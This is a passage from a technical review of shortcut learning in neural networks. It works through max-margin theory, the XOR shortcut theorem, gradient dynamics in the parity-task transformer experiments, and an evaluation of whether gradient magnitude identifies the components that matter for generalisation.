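Their main example resembles the two-feature model above. The core feature again equals the label, and the shortcut is 10 times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. The important addition is 298 inputs of random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but on the test data it was still no better than chance after 100,000 epochs (passes through the training data).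 It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

The noise gives the model another way to fit the conflicting training examples. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. In a linear model, the direction of the weights then approaches that of the max-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

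Using only the core feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The shortcut is 10 times larger, so a weight of about 0.1 fits the consistent examples equally well. This leaves the conflicting examples wrong, but each has its own random pattern of noise, and the model can correct them by adding small weights that match those patterns. When there are many noise inputs, the patterns barely overlap, so the added weights have little effect on the other examples. With *k* conflicting examples and *d* inputs, the sum of squares is roughly 1/100 + 4*k*/*d*. If *d* is much larger than *k*, this is far below 1, so using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the core feature.

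Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. With about 100 conflicting examples, the proof needs far more inputs than the 300 in the experiment, which suggests that the effect is broader than the theorem. The model in the experiment also had fewer weights than training examples, so its reliance on the shortcut can't be explained by an oversized model. In a version with 800 inputs, weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50% at best, and stronger weight decay lowered it, since a tight limit on the weights favours the feature that needs the smallest weight.

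Puli and colleagues' remedy, margin control, uses a loss that falls until the margin reaches a threshold and then rises. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the two-feature model, the margin is the core weight plus 4 times the spurious weight on consistent examples, and the core weight minus 4 times the spurious weight on conflicting ones. The two are equal only if the spurious weight is zero. They prove that the same holds with noise, as long as there are fewer inputs than training examples. In their linear example, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

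Spectral decoupling, one of the four margin-control losses tested, works in the linear example even though that example violates the starvation theory's assumption that training examples are nearly unrelated to one another. Its success there is therefore not evidence for the theory, and equal margins explain the result more simply.

The gains are smaller on real data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature.

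| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Margin control (lowest and highest of four losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

All four losses improved on ordinary training but left many errors. Puli and colleagues noticed wrong labels in CelebA, which may explain some of the remaining errors on that dataset. The results of ordinary training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing too far. This would fit their explanation, but their evidence is mainly a comparison of two sets of loss curves.

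### Predictivity and availability

In the examples so far, the shortcut's advantage came from its size. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the broader term "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They distinguish availability from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label.

They generated data with one core and one shortcut feature, and controlled both properties. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, or less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which disguises it. They then measured how closely a trained network's answers followed each feature, and compared this with the best possible classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because it carries real information. The resulting "shortcut bias" is zero if the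 network uses the shortcut as much as the best classifier does, and can be as high as 1.

When the shortcut and the core feature were both 90% predictive, networks relied more on the shortcut, which was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. In another set of runs, where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks had more bias. Networks with nonlinear neurons also had more bias than linear ones.

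Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour encoded one feature. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts.

Hermann and colleagues also prove, for very wide two-layer networks and with several approximations, that availability causes no bias in linear networks but does in networks with ReLU neurons (which turn negative values into zero). Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely heavily on an amplified shortcut, because their data were different. Hermann and colleagues' features were imperfect predictors and their inputs contained no extra noise, so the model could not fit the training data perfectly. It had one best set of weights, and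 a linear model can cancel any amplification by making a weight smaller. In Puli and colleagues' example, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent approached the smallest of them, which makes the size of each feature important.

Availability is easy to control in generated data but hard to measure in photographs. The low-frequency shortcuts that Şirin and colleagues found are probably the best real-world example, but the effect varied a lot between datasets. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday objects, and by much more on textured images.

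### A theorem about a simple shortcut and a harder rule

Gradient descent can also learn a feature sooner because the rule that uses it is simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1, so no feature is larger than another. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a share *q* of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

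The first two numbers predict the label only in combination. The third number has a correlation of 1 − 2*q* with the label, or 0.8 if *q* is 10%, so it affects the gradient immediately. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorise exceptions as the model of Puli and colleagues did. Training has three phases, whose lengths depend on *d* and the learning rate *η*.

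| Phase | Approximate length in steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log *d* / *d*) / *η* | In every neuron, the weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight |
| Ib | log(log *d*) / *η* | The spurious weights grow exponentially, until the spurious feature decides the answer on nearly all inputs |
| II | Most of the training run | The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the large margins they produce suppress the learning of XOR |

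In phase Ib, the network's response to the XOR rule also grows exponentially and is not yet suppressed, but it starts much smaller than the response to the shortcut, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of *d*. The suppression in phase II resembles gradient starvation because it comes from the shrinking error signal on examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, requires *q* to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, and the network's width, starting weights, learning rate and batch size to fall within suitable ranges. Under these conditions, after about log(*d*)/*η* steps, accuracy almost certainly approaches 100% on consistent examples and 0% on conflicting ones as *d* increases. The same number of steps would be enough to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

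The restriction on *q* matters because real datasets have a fixed share of conflicting examples, such as 5% in Waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that the network learns the shortcut first also holds for a fixed *q*, but they need the restriction to prove that the shortcut continues to dominate in phase II. The phase II proof also covers only a limited number of steps, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR with more training.

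For larger fixed values of *q*, the evidence comes from simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons. The spurious weights first grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, but it kept the spurious feature in separate neurons from those that had learned XOR.

They also prove that, in a simplified model of one neuron, the response to XOR eventually overtakes the response to the shortcut. The XOR response grows at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. In this model, the neuron learns the core rule later when exceptions are rare, but still learns it. The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues look similar, since worst-group accuracy was much higher after full training than after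 one pass through the data. However, that network was pretrained and saw the same images repeatedly, so memorisation or the small number of waterbirds could also explain part of the pattern.

### When the core feature has the head start

The training data can remove a shortcut's early advantage. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a single-layer transformer that has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger. The transformer can learn the general rule, which is to find the earlier trigger as an induction head does, or a shortcut based on position. Varying the distance between the triggers discourages the shortcut by making position less informative. Using a wider variety of trigger tokens favors the shortcut, because it weakens the signal for the general rule. The analysis uses a simplified model of early gradient descent, so it describes which rule gets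 the first large updates.

Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, describe conditions under which ordinary training filters out spurious features, an effect they call correlation crowding-out. In their simplified transformer, the features that cause the label are strongly correlated. The weights along the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while the others stay small, and attention then shifts from the spurious features, which are further down the causal chain, to the causes. They prove that training converges to a predictor that relies almost exclusively on the causes if the data meet a "dominant-coordinate" condition. They also report the effect in simulations and in real vision and language tasks.

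This is consistent with the XOR theorem because the two results make almost opposite assumptions about the core features. In the XOR data, the two core inputs are independent and neither predicts the label alone, so they provide very little gradient at the start. Zhang and colleagues' causal features are correlated, so their gradients can reinforce each other. Their model also uses attention, which the XOR network lacks. Puli and colleagues' example has only one core feature, which is much smaller than the shortcut.

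The two-feature model roughly illustrates why correlation among core features helps, though it has no attention, so it omits part of Zhang and colleagues' mechanism. If 20 identical copies replace the single core feature, each copy's weight still receives a first update of 0.5, but together the copies contribute 10 to the score, compared with 6.4 from the spurious feature. The margin on conflicting examples becomes 3.6 instead of −5.9, so the model gets every example right after one step. The spurious weight still has the largest gradient of any single weight, at 1.6, even though the core features determine every answer.

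## How gradients change once a shortcut fits most of the data

The spurious weight has the largest gradient in both of the first two training steps of the two-feature model, first because the shortcut fits most of the data and then because it gets the remaining data wrong.

### The second step by hand

After the first step, the spurious weight is 1.6 and the core weight is 0.5. The margin is 6.9 on shortcut-consistent examples, which are 90% of the data, and −5.9 on shortcut-conflicting ones. The error signal *p* is therefore about 0.001 on a consistent example and 0.997 on a conflicting one.

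| | Push from consistent examples | Push from conflicting examples | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious weight | 0.9 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 | 0.1 × 0.997 × (−4) = −0.399 | −0.40 |
| Core weight | 0.9 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.997 × 1 = 0.100 | +0.10 |

The gradient on the spurious weight is still four times as large as the gradient on the core weight, but it now shrinks the spurious weight. Gradient magnitude does not reflect this change of sign, so a search for the weight with the largest gradient would pick the spurious weight at both steps, even though training builds the shortcut at the first step and starts to remove it at the second.

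The pattern changes again a few steps later.

| Step | Update to spurious weight | Update to core weight | Spurious contribution to the score afterwards | Core contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.60 | +0.50 | 6.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.40 | +0.10 | 4.82 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.31 | +0.11 | 2.07 | 0.81 |
| 6 | +0.004 | +0.13 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

At step 6, the spurious weight has almost no gradient, yet the shortcut determines every prediction, so the model gets every conflicting example wrong. The gradient is tiny because the consistent examples push the weight up by 0.267 and the conflicting ones push it down by 0.263. Computing the gradient separately on the two kinds of example would show both effects. By step 10, the model classifies every example correctly, although the shortcut still contributes nearly as much to the score as the core feature.

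### Shortcut saturation

A shortcut is saturated when it fits the consistent examples so well that they hardly strengthen it any further. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of the XOR task gives the point at which this happens. Let *q* be the share of conflicting examples and *m* the margin that the shortcut produces on consistent ones. In the later phase of training, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the spurious weight grows at a rate proportional to

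1 − *q* − 1/(1 + e^−*m*).

This is positive when *m* is small and reaches zero at *m* = log((1 − *q*)/*q*). This balance point is 2.2 if 10% of examples conflict, 2.9 if 5% do and 4.6 if 1% do. The spurious weight shrinks when *m* is above it. With 10% conflicting examples, *p* at the balance point is 0.1 on a consistent example and 0.9 on a conflicting one. Each conflicting example then contributes a gradient nine times as large, which offsets the ninefold greater number of consistent examples.

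In the two-feature model, the second step reversed sharply because the first step had carried the shortcut's contribution to 6.4, far past the balance point. Much of this overshoot was due to the learning rate of 1. With very small steps, the spurious weight would approach its balance point gradually, its gradient would shrink, and the core weight would soon have the larger gradient. A large gradient that removes a shortcut can therefore occur during training, but doesn't have to.

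The losses on majority and minority examples separate very early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a linearised network where the spurious feature has a large enough advantage, the expected loss during an initial period is at most log 2 (about 0.69) on the majority and at least log 2 on the minority. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of exactly log 2, so during this period the average loss on minority examples is no lower than before training.

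### Large and small learning rates

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that large steps help networks stop relying on shortcuts. Large steps make the weights and scores grow quickly, so a network that relies on a shortcut becomes confidently wrong on examples that conflict with it, and those examples then account for most of the loss. In the two-feature model after one step, they make up a tenth of the data but more than 99% of the loss.

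Researchers trained networks on coloured digits, with colour misleading in 2.5% of the training images, and tested them on images where colour was uninformative. As they varied the learning rate, a ResNet-18's test accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%, with higher rates generally doing better. The effect was much smaller for a simple fully connected network (73% to 76%). For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 41% to 48%, so it remained low even at the best learning rate.

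Barsbey and colleagues also followed the neurons of a fully connected network trained at a high learning rate. In the example they show, a neuron relied more and more on colour until a large gradient update abruptly reduced that reliance. They say the update was "presumably" due to conflicting examples. If they are right, a very large gradient on a neuron can mean that training is removing a shortcut from it. They did not ablate the neuron to check how much it affected the network's answers.

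Their theory makes the stronger claim that, as the network's scores grow, the gradient on the parts that use the spurious feature becomes exponentially larger than the gradient on the parts that use the core feature. The proof assumes that the network divides cleanly into such parts, and that the core parts have already settled and receive no gradient from conflicting examples. Most of the conclusion follows from the second assumption, which fails in the two-feature model. There, the gradient from conflicting examples is a quarter as large on the core weight as on the spurious weight.

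Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates also help by keeping the margins on different examples more even. Barsbey and colleagues compared average losses on two digit datasets and found that the losses on consistent and conflicting examples were closer together at low learning rates, the opposite of what this predicts. The difference was small on the coloured digits, but the results are enough to doubt that even margins are the general explanation.

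### Memorisation can remove the pressure

Once a network has memorised the examples that conflict with a shortcut, their gradients no longer push it away from the shortcut, as in Puli and colleagues' linear example. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a nearly identical linear model, in which the spurious feature was 5 times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 90% of the training examples. Without noise in the inputs, the model first learned the shortcut and then moved to the core feature. With noise, it memorised the conflicting examples and kept the shortcut.

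Once a network has memorised the training examples that its shortcut gets wrong, the error signal is close to zero on every training example. Even the weights that carry the shortcut then have small gradients on the training data, so measuring gradients there can miss them. These weights can still have large gradients on new examples that conflict with the shortcut, which the network gets wrong.

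Bayat and colleagues designed a training method that restores the missing error signal. When networks that have not seen an example predict it wrongly, the method shifts the scores so that the example keeps a high loss until the main network fits it by a larger margin. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, with group labels used only to choose among trained models. The improvement suggests that the lost error signal matters in real images, though the method also gives rare groups more weight, which could help for other reasons.

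### Parity and the largest number

A July 2026 study of small transformers measured these gradients on a task whose correct rule is hard to learn. Each input is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network has to decide whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. The researchers made this shortcut correct in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples. At 50% it carries no information about the label.

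The transformers had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer, and were trained for 15,000 epochs. Each setting had 30 runs with different random seeds. A run counted as generalising if it reached, at any point during training, 100% accuracy on new examples where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
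| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A stronger spurious correlation made the one-layer networks worse and the two-layer networks better. The two-layer result is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for shortcuts, yet the largest network here never generalised from balanced data.

When the shortcut was right in 90% of examples, nearly all runs had almost perfect accuracy on consistent examples and close to zero on conflicting ones by the first measurement. The one-layer networks almost always kept relying on the shortcut. In most of the two-layer runs, accuracy on conflicting examples later rose to 100% while accuracy on consistent examples stayed around 99%. The rise began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training.

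The researchers attribute this to "gradient amplification". Once the shortcut fits the consistent examples, their gradients shrink and most of the gradient comes from the conflicting examples. A two-layer network has enough capacity to learn the sum from that gradient, while in a one-layer network the two rules compete for the same weights. With balanced data no shortcut forms, so neither kind of example comes to dominate the gradient.

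To support this, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights separately on examples that conflict with the shortcut and examples consistent with it, then divided the size of the first gradient by the size of the second. The ratio was 0.99 for the largest network trained on balanced data, and much higher when the shortcut was right in 90% of examples.

| Network | Conflicting gradient ÷ consistent gradient | The same ratio divided by 9 |
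|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Two layers, one head | 26.7 (median 12.1) | 3.0 (median 1.3) |
| Two layers, two heads | 16.8 | 1.9 |

### What the ratio would be if training had stalled

The last column comes from a check that is this reference's own and not part of the study. Let *r* be the share of consistent examples, and let **g**₁ and **g**₂ be the average gradients on consistent and conflicting examples. The gradient that training follows is

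*r* **g**₁ + (1 − *r*) **g**₂.

At a stationary point, where training has nothing left to change, this sum is zero, so *r* **g**₁ = −(1 − *r*) **g**₂. The two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, which means that the cosine of the angle between them is −1. Their sizes must also satisfy

size of **g**₂ ÷ size of **g**₁ = *r*/(1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.9, the ratio is 9 for any network and any pair of rules, as long as neither gradient is zero.

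The trapped networks with one layer and one head fit this closely, with a ratio of 8.8 and a cosine of −0.98. Together, these figures mean that the conflicting examples cancel about 80% of the gradient from the consistent ones. The large ratio in these networks is therefore a sign that training has almost stalled, not that the conflicting examples are driving the network towards the correct rule, which they never did in these runs.

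A ratio of 9 makes more sense as a break-even point, above which the conflicting examples push harder in total than the consistent ones. The researchers also arrive at 9, by counting examples, but treat it as a floor that the two-layer networks exceed. At a ratio of 16.8, the conflicting examples push 1.9 times as hard, so the imbalance is real but much smaller than the ratio itself. For the two-layer networks with one head, a few extreme runs raise the mean, and the typical imbalance is only about 1.3.

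Even a ratio well above 9 doesn't show that amplification causes generalisation. Learning the correct rule may itself raise the ratio, and the researchers suggest that the reorganisation of the network further suppresses the consistent gradient. Once a network solves the task, both gradients are also very small, so their ratio can vary widely. A better test would be to scale the conflicting gradient up or down during training and see whether more or fewer runs generalise.

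The check is limited because it concerns gradients on the training data, while the researchers appear to have used separate sets of new examples. Gradients on the two kinds of data should be similar unless the network has memorised its training examples, and the close match suggests that the trapped networks had not memorised many.

Weight decay also changes the condition. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that AdamW, a widely used optimiser with weight decay, does not generally stop where the gradient of the loss is zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the exact condition for each weight *θ* with gradient *g*:

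*g* / (|*g*| + *ε*) + *λθ* = 0,

where *λ* is the weight decay and *ε* is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. With the study's main weight decay of 0.1, a weight of size 1 would stop with a gradient of about 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero. Only weights close to 10 could keep a substantial gradient. Random variation between batches can make the remaining gradient larger, but the zero-gradient condition is probably a good approximation here.

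### Attention and ablation in the parity networks

The attention heads give more direct evidence of which rule the networks used. A head that implements the shortcut has to find the largest number, so the researchers measured the rank correlation between a number's size and how strongly the head matches it. A correlation of 1 means that larger numbers always match more strongly.

When the shortcut was right in 90% of examples, this correlation reached 0.99 in the trapped networks with one layer and one head, and was still 0.97 at the end of training. In the largest networks that generalised, it reached 0.98 and then fell to 0.68. Both groups had therefore formed a strong shortcut, but it later weakened only in the larger ones. With balanced data, the correlation in the largest networks never exceeded about 0.30.

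The share of attention on the largest number followed the same pattern. Spreading attention evenly over the five numbers would give 0.2.

| Network (shortcut right in 90%) | Runs that generalised | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | none | 0.99 |
| Two layers, one head | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.22 | 0.62 |

These figures come from a single test list, measured at the end of training. They show that attention to the largest number goes along with failure, but nobody reduced that attention to see whether the network would then generalise.

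The researchers ran an ablation on a related task, where the shortcut is whether the first number in the list is odd or even. Setting the attention output to zero in trapped networks with one layer and one head raised accuracy on conflicting examples by 0.42. In the largest networks that generalised, the same ablation lowered that accuracy by 0.28 on average, with a spread of 0.30 between runs.

The ablation may have produced the rise of 0.42 simply by leaving the network guessing, although the rise looks like the removal of a shortcut. A trapped network scores close to zero on conflicting examples, so the increase brings it to roughly 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the network reads its answer from the last position, as the attention measurements suggest, removing its only head leaves it with no information about the numbers. The ablation shows that the head carried the information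 behind the wrong answers, but not that it carried only the shortcut.

A stricter test counted a head as serving both kinds of example only if removing it lowered accuracy on both, and patching its activations from one kind to the other transferred in both directions. At the moment two-layer networks generalised, 96% to 100% of their heads passed. Of the 30 runs with one layer and two heads, 9 also developed a head that passed, but only one of the 30 generalised, so a network can contain such a head and still follow the shortcut.

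### Other tasks and solutions that did not last

The effect of the shortcut's strength appeared in all four main tasks. With the first number as the shortcut, the largest networks generalised in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs as the shortcut became more reliable. The other two tasks asked for the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, so a useless shortcut is right a third of the time. In the version based on the first number, a shortcut that was right less often than this helped about as much as one that was right more often. The largest networks generalised in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none when it was right 33% of the time and in 90% when it was right half the time.

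The benefit of a second layer is less reliable. In the remainder task based on the largest number, networks with one layer and one head generalised in 50% of runs at the highest shortcut ratio, while no two-layer network generalised in more than 27% of runs at any ratio. The researchers can't explain this reversal. Balanced data isn't always harmful either. On an easier version of the original task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the largest networks generalised in all 10 runs at every ratio. These results all come from small networks on artificial tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often the same thing happens with photographs or ordinary text.

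Many networks also lost the correct rule after finding it. With a stronger weight decay of 0.4, 21 of the 30 largest networks (70%) reached 100% on conflicting examples in the original task, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance, so only 6 (20%) kept the correct rule. Some runs with the weaker weight decay regressed too. The 77% in the first table counts networks that found the rule at some point, and fewer may have still had it at the end.

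Rounding errors are one possible cause of sudden jumps in the loss late in training, which Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the score for the correct class exceeds the others by about 16, the computed gradient on that score becomes exactly zero, while the gradients on the other scores do not. The weights then drift until some examples drop back below the threshold and their gradients reappear. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Because that average is tiny by then, the next update is about 50 times larger than the one before and can raise the loss to the level of guessing. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the jumps.

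Barron and colleagues fixed the formula for the loss instead. They trained networks without weight decay to combine two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 97. A single jump cut one network's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the network with the corrected formula reached 85%. With weight decay and an easier task, the damage was smaller (94% against 100%). Nobody has tested whether the corrected formula would stop the parity networks from returning to their shortcuts.

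## Whether gradient size identifies the components that matter for generalisation

The parity study computed gradients separately on examples that fit the shortcut and examples that didn't. Most methods for ranking components instead give each component a single gradient score across all examples together and treat a high score as a sign of importance. Ye's paper, published in February 2026 and revised in May as *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), is the most direct test of whether such a score identifies the components that matter for generalisation.

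### Estimating the effect of a removal

Gradient times activation is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line. The same idea works for any replacement value, such as the component's average output. If an ablation changes the output from *h* to *h*′, the estimated change in the loss is

(*h*′ − *h*) × ∂*L*/∂*h*.

The gradient supplies the slope, and the change in output supplies the distance.

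The size of a weight's gradient measures how steeply the loss changes with that weight, but not how far the weight would move if it were removed. Also, at a minimum of the training loss, the gradient on every weight averages to zero over the training data, even in parts that the network can't do without. Suppose a weight has a gradient of +3 on half of the examples and −3 on the other half. The size of its average gradient is 0, while the average size of its gradients is 3.

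In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) scored whole channels, each of which has many weights. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, the first-order effect of setting it to zero is −*g* × *w*. When they added these products over a large group of weights and squared the total, the score was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the group, because the expected gradients tend to zero and the products largely cancel. Squaring each product before adding them prevents this cancellation, and the resulting score reflects how much the gradient varies between examples.

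First-order estimates can still be very accurate. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three scores and the measured effect of removing each channel, in networks trained on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, taken just after normalisation | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
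| Size of the weights | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times activation, as in the 2016 method | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The best score depends on taking the gradient just after batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel. In a smaller network, taking it just before normalisation cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.28 for one set of channels. All of these measurements used images like the training images, so they show importance for in-distribution (ID) performance.

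The weight gradient also depends on how a component's scaling is split between its weights. In the one-neuron network from the first section, the input is 1 and the neuron's weight and output multiplier are both 2, so the score is 4. Changing the weight to 8 and the multiplier to 0.5 gives the same score for every input. But the gradient on the weight falls from 0.036 to 0.009 and the gradient on the multiplier rises from 0.036 to 0.144, so the overall size of the gradient almost triples. Gradient times weight is 0.072 in both versions. An attention head can be rescaled in the same way, because its value matrix extracts information from each token and its output matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

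### Two heads that do the same work

Suppose two attention heads each add 4 to a score that starts at −3, and the network answers correctly when the total is positive.

| | Score | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads present | 5 | Right | 0.007 |
| One head removed | 1 | Right | 0.31 |
| Both heads removed | −3 | Wrong | 3.05 |

Both heads receive the same gradient, about 0.007 per unit of output. Ablating either head alone doesn't reduce accuracy, so each looks dispensable, but the network fails when both are ablated. A single head that adds 8 would receive the same gradient per unit of output, and ablating it would make the answer wrong. So the gradient doesn't show whether a head has a backup.

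Gradient times activation doesn't solve this either. It predicts that removing one head will raise the loss by 0.027, but the actual rise is 0.31. For removing both heads, it predicts 0.054, but the actual rise is 3.04. A first-order estimate for two components is always the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't detect redundancy. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives the leading correction as the product of the two changes in output and a second derivative that links them. The number of measurements needed to calculate this for every pair grows with the square of the number of components.

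These figures would be the same whether both heads responded to the background of a photograph or both to the bird. A large gradient combined with a small individual effect is evidence that the heads are redundant, but it isn't evidence for or against what they both do being a shortcut.

Other forms of redundancy make the gradient too small. An attention head converts its matching scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens carrying the same information. If one token's score is deleted, its weight moves to the other token, so the head's output changes only if both scores are deleted. The gradient on each score is close to zero, and Edin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all the tokens with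 substantial weight contribute equally to the answer.

*AtP* (2024) found two more ways in which first-order estimates miss important components. One occurs when attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight already on one token, so small changes to the scores have almost no effect. The other occurs when large positive and negative effects cancel. Gradients can overstate a component's individual importance when heads add similar outputs, and understate it when attention shifts between similar tokens.

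### Ye's experiment

Ye trained small transformers either to reverse or to sort a list of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Each network had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, for 20 components in total. The training lists had 3 to 7 numbers and the OOD test lists had 8 to 11. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. For each network, Ye chose a test length at which accuracy was between 20% and 75%, so that it had room to fall.

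The gradient magnitude of component *i* is

*G*ᵢ = average over 50 OOD batches of (size of the loss gradient on the component's weights ÷ √*N*ᵢ),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of weights. For an attention head, Ye used only the value and output matrices. The causal importance is

*C*ᵢ = OOD accuracy of the intact network − OOD accuracy with component *i* ablated.

Ye then ranked the 20 components on both measures, from 1 for the smallest to 20 for the largest, and subtracted:

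rank gap = rank of *G*ᵢ − rank of *C*ᵢ.

A component is a "Gradient Bloat" if its gap is 6 or more, meaning its gradient ranks well above its importance, and a "Hidden Hero" if its gap is −6 or less. A component with a very large gradient that is also very important gets neither label, so the "Bloats" are only some of the high-gradient components.

The threshold of 6 is fairly loose. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 52% of components would still get one of the labels. In the May version, 66 of the 160 attention heads in the sorting networks (41%) got one.

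The main result is the rank correlation between gradient magnitude and causal importance, which changed little between the two versions.

| Version | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| May 2026, mean ablation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| May 2026, zero ablation | 0.73 | 0.34 |

On list reversal, gradient magnitude predicts fairly well which components matter for longer lists. This is a problem for the general claim that high-gradient components are shortcuts, since removing a shortcut shouldn't lower accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails.

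On sorting, the correlation is weak and ranges from 0.64 in one network to −0.18 in another. Ye describes the gradient in the second network as "actively inversely predictive" of importance. But the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 20 components typically differs from zero by about 0.23 by chance, so a single result of −0.18 is weak evidence of an inverse relationship. A preliminary comparison using patching instead of ablation gave −0.445, but it also covered only one network.

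### The February version

The idea that high-gradient components are shortcuts comes from the February version, in which Ye interpreted high-gradient components with little importance as noise or "overfitting circuits". Removing a shortcut component should lower in-distribution accuracy without lowering out-of-distribution accuracy.

The February results don't establish that pattern. The 39-point fall in ID accuracy occurred in one of nine sorting networks. The average fall across all nine was 2.9 points, with a spread of 14.4 between networks, so the other eight must have gained about 1.6 points on average. The comparison omits another network that appears elsewhere in the paper.

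Ye gives no OOD result for the network with the 39-point fall, the only fall large enough to suggest a shortcut. That result would help to confirm or rule out a shortcut. The paper's main pruning figures also come from single networks, which is weak evidence for a general claim when results vary this much between training runs.

### The May version

The revised paper reports averages over nine reversal networks and ten sorting networks. In each network, Ye removed the top two components with each label and measured the change in OOD accuracy.

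| Components removed | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Two "Hidden Heroes" | −36.4 points (spread 22.8) | −13.9 points (spread 9.4) |
| Two "Gradient Bloats" | −10.1 points (spread 10.4) | −25.4 points (spread 23.2) |

The reversal result follows partly from how the components were labelled. Ye had labelled components "Hidden Heroes" because removing them reduced OOD accuracy more than their gradients suggested, so it isn't surprising that removing them again reduced it a lot. The sorting result is more informative because it is the opposite of what the labels would predict. Removing any one of the "Gradient Bloats" had seemed to matter little, yet removing two together did more damage than removing two "Hidden Heroes". But results varied widely across only ten networks, so the difference of 11.5 points between the two groups could be due to chance.

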